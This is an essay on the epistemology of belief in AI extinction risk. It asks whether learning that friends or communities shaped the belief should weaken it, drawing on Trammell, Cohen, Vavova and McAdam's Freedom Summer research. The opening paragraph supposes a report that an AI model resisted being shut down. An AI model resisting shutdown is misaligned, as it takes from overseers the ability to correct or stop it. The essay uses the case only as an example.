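One way to separate pressure from evidence is to ask whether a friend would have acted differently if the facts had been different. A friend can forward an accurate report that an AI model resisted being shut down only if it did resist, whereas a friend who turns cold whenever anyone doubts the danger would do that either way. Many friends probably do some of both. They may also forward only the reports that support their side, so that each report is accurate but the collection is misleading.

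Even honest discussion can mislead people about how strong a case is. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes an argument by Philip Trammell about who stays to hear the later stages of a debate. Suppose the case for a claim has five steps, each of which convinces 70 per cent of listeners whether or not the claim is true. Suppose also that reactions to the steps are unrelated, and that people stop listening at the first step they reject. Of 1,000 people who start, 700 accept the first step, 490 the second, 343 the third, 240 the fourth and 168 the fifth.

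Of the 240 people who heard the whole case, 70 per cent believe it, but if all 1,000 had heard every step, only about 17 per cent would have accepted them all. Each sceptic will also have stopped at a step that most listeners accept, so believers can feel they have an answer to every sceptic.

This filter also works on true claims. A forecaster Sempere quotes compared AI risk with Christian theology, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents. The forecaster conceded, though, that supporters of evolution had built similar resources against creationists. The filter therefore makes it weaker evidence for AI risk that the people who know the arguments best tend to believe them, but it does not show that any of the arguments is bad.

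Replying to the post, a LessWrong user called Raemon described holding back at first because clever people might argue convincingly for AI risk even if it weren't real. Over four years, reading critics such as Robin Hanson helped change Raemon's mind, because the critics didn't seem to address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies from critics count as some evidence, but thought the filter was so hard to remove that arguments can supply only limited evidence. Reading the other side is still the right thing to do, but a person who has stayed for four years has also passed through the filter.

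### When the origin of a belief should worry the believer

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He came to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. Later he realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept this distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups had heard the same arguments. Vavova (2016) recounts in *Irrelevant Influences* that this disturbed Cohen, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound. People who owe their religion or politics to their upbringing face the same problem.

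But influences of this kind shape nearly every belief. If that were enough to make a belief unjustified, almost all beliefs would be unjustified, including the critic's. Philosophers have therefore tried to identify which influences should make us doubt a belief.

White thinks such cases are worrying only because of something else, usually disagreement. In White's view, Cohen should be troubled that able people at Harvard considered the same arguments and rejected the conclusion, but how Cohen came to his own view gives him no further reason to worry. Vavova disagrees and imagines an experiment in which someone watches a short video, reads data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and becomes convinced that they do. The experimenters then reveal that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to read the data that way, and they won't say which half.

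The participant has to set aside the data and her own reading of it, and ask how likely it is that the video she saw distorted her judgement. The chance is 50 per cent, so she should become less confident, even if she has never met anyone who disagrees with her. She cannot reasonably reply that pets do help and that she must therefore have seen the harmless video, because that assumes the point in doubt.

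Vavova concludes that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A stricter rule would make them revise it unless they had good independent reason to think they were *not* mistaken. Vavova rejects that rule because it would lead to doubt about everything, since nobody can set aside all their beliefs at once and still have a way to check them. Under the milder rule, a believer in AI extinction risk who learns that her friends influenced her does not have to change her mind unless she also learns something that suggests they misled her.

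How far someone should change a belief after learning how they came to it depends on whether they have lost a reason for it or gained a reason against it. Suppose a student's own reading leads her to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent. A friend she considers well informed says 30 per cent, so she raises her estimate to 15. Then she discovers that the friend was only repeating a number heard at a party. She has lost her reason for the higher estimate and should return to about 5 per cent.

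This discovery is not evidence that AI is safe, so it gives her no reason to go below 5 per cent. To go lower, she would need a reason against the belief, such as an experiment in which a method of controlling AI worked much better than she had expected. She would also have to reconsider the 5 per cent if she learned that the same friend had chosen every book on her reading list.

The third premise is therefore too strong. A defensible version is that a belief loses support to the extent that the believer has good reason, apart from the arguments about AI, to think the influence misled her. Many people who came to the belief through a university group are probably in what Yarandi (2023) calls gray cases, in which learning about an influence causes worry but does not justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that people in such cases have a reason to address the worry. They could, for example,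 read the best critics or try the argument on people with no stake in it.

### Sceptics have friends and employers too

A researcher who dismisses the danger may have lunch every day with colleagues who agree, work for a company that sells AI, and hope to stay in that job for decades. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, says of people in the AI debate that "some are motivated by potential business revenue, others by national security concerns". Bengio's career gave him strong reasons to keep his old opinion. People who leave a community also make new friends, who may find their former views embarrassing. If the third premise disqualifies believers, it also disqualifies many of these people, which leaves open whether AI is dangerous.

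The critic can answer that some influences are worse than others. The rationalist community is small and close-knit, and its members often cite one another, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement among people who hardly know each other. Vavova's discussion of Cohen gives this answer some support. Cohen could have kept his belief if he had had reason to think that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by a charismatic teacher, perhaps because their community was smaller and more concentrated.

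Agreement can be much stronger evidence when people reach it independently. Suppose a careful person is twice as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false. If ten such people accept the claim independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one works it out and the other nine copy the answer, the odds only double. Real communities are somewhere in between, because members check some of what they hear and take the rest on trust.

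The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament were not independent of the movement, since many had attended its meetups. But a large and varied group can lack independence too. For example, millions of voters may have taken their view of AI from the same film or a few interviews with Hinton.

Researchers could test the critic's answer by asking believers which arguments persuaded them and tracing each argument to its source. If most led back to two or three writers whose claims few readers had checked, the community's agreement would be weak evidence for the belief. Researchers could also follow people who move to the Bay Area and compare them with similar people who read the same material at home. If only the movers' estimates of the risk rose, and fell again after they left, that would suggest the rise came from the people around them rather than from the arguments.

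Trammell's reasoning suggests another test, in which randomly chosen people would hear the entire case for AI extinction risk and the best replies to it. The eight-week forecasting project in 2023 came closest to this, but it chose people for the views they already held, and neither side changed its views much.

A poor record of prediction would be better evidence against the community than anything about its members' friendships. So far there is little sign that outsiders have predicted AI progress better. Superforecasters, for example, thought it very unlikely that AI would do as well at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 as it did. But predicting how fast AI will improve is a different task from predicting whether it will kill people, and nobody can score forecasts of extinction in time to use the result.

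### How friends recruited for Freedom Summer

The debunking argument may also appeal to people because they associate recruitment through friends with cults. Ordinary political causes recruit this way too. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who took part in the 1964 Freedom Summer project with those of 241 who withdrew.

This design has two advantages over the studies of converts to Nichiren Shoshu and Miss Lee's sect. It includes people who nearly joined, and it uses forms that applicants filled in before the summer, so their experiences that summer could not have affected their answers.

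The volunteers who went to Freedom Summer belonged to more organisations than those who withdrew, had done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. McAdam wrote in his 1988 book that they "were not appreciably more committed to Freedom Summer than the no-shows" (quoted in Milan 2017, *Activism and social linkages*). Their ties put them in a better position to act on their commitment. It is hard to say how much of this was due to friendship alone, because someone who had already done civil rights work would naturally know more of the other volunteers.

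Later research on protest has found broadly similar results. *How strong are strong ties?* (2009) compared people who accepted an invitation to protest with people who refused, which Snow and Phillips could not do. A close tie to the person asking roughly doubled the chance of accepting, though the effect depended on whether people had the resources to take part.

Other kinds of social tie may not help at all. Biggs (2006), in *Who Joined the Sit-ins and Why*, analysed a 1962 survey of 255 students at Black colleges in the American South. Students who went to church frequently were less likely to have joined the sit-ins against segregation, although activist ministers made protest more likely. Social contacts seem to have drawn students in only if those contacts supported the protest.

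Many of the Freedom Summer volunteers had friends on the project, but few people today would take that as a reason to think they were wrong about Black Americans' right to vote. Recruitment through friends is therefore not evidence that a cause is religious or mistaken, or that it is right.

A critic could fairly reply that all 961 applicants already supported civil rights when they applied. McAdam's study explains who acted on a belief, so the closest parallel in AI is the step from worrying about extinction to taking a job in AI safety. The study cannot show whether friends created the worry.

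### Whether to call it conversion

The best reason to keep the word "conversion" is that it describes something milder words miss. A woman who starts to judge everything else in her life by the danger from AI has changed more than an opinion. "Persuasion" suggests that argument changed her mind, which may be false, and "recruitment" leaves out the change in her outlook. "Conversion" also links her case to sixty years of research, which would prompt an investigator to ask whom she knew before she believed and to be careful with her memories of being unhappy beforehand.

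The best reason to drop the word "convert" is that most readers are not sociologists and are likely to take it to mean someone who has adopted a faith, which many of them think of as belief without evidence. Using the word can therefore lead them to accept the second premise of the debunking argument before anyone has defended it. People also often call someone who comes to fear AI a convert, but say that someone who stops fearing it has merely reconsidered. For most believers the word is inaccurate even in its technical sense, because their new opinion builds on what they already thought.

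That last point seems decisive for headlines, surveys and any general description of people who worry about AI. "Conversion" is still the right word for the few whose whole outlook has changed, as long as writers also use it for a former believer who reorganises his life around the conviction that the danger is a fraud. It doesn't fit the professor who went on working on medical imaging, because she only changed her mind about a risk.
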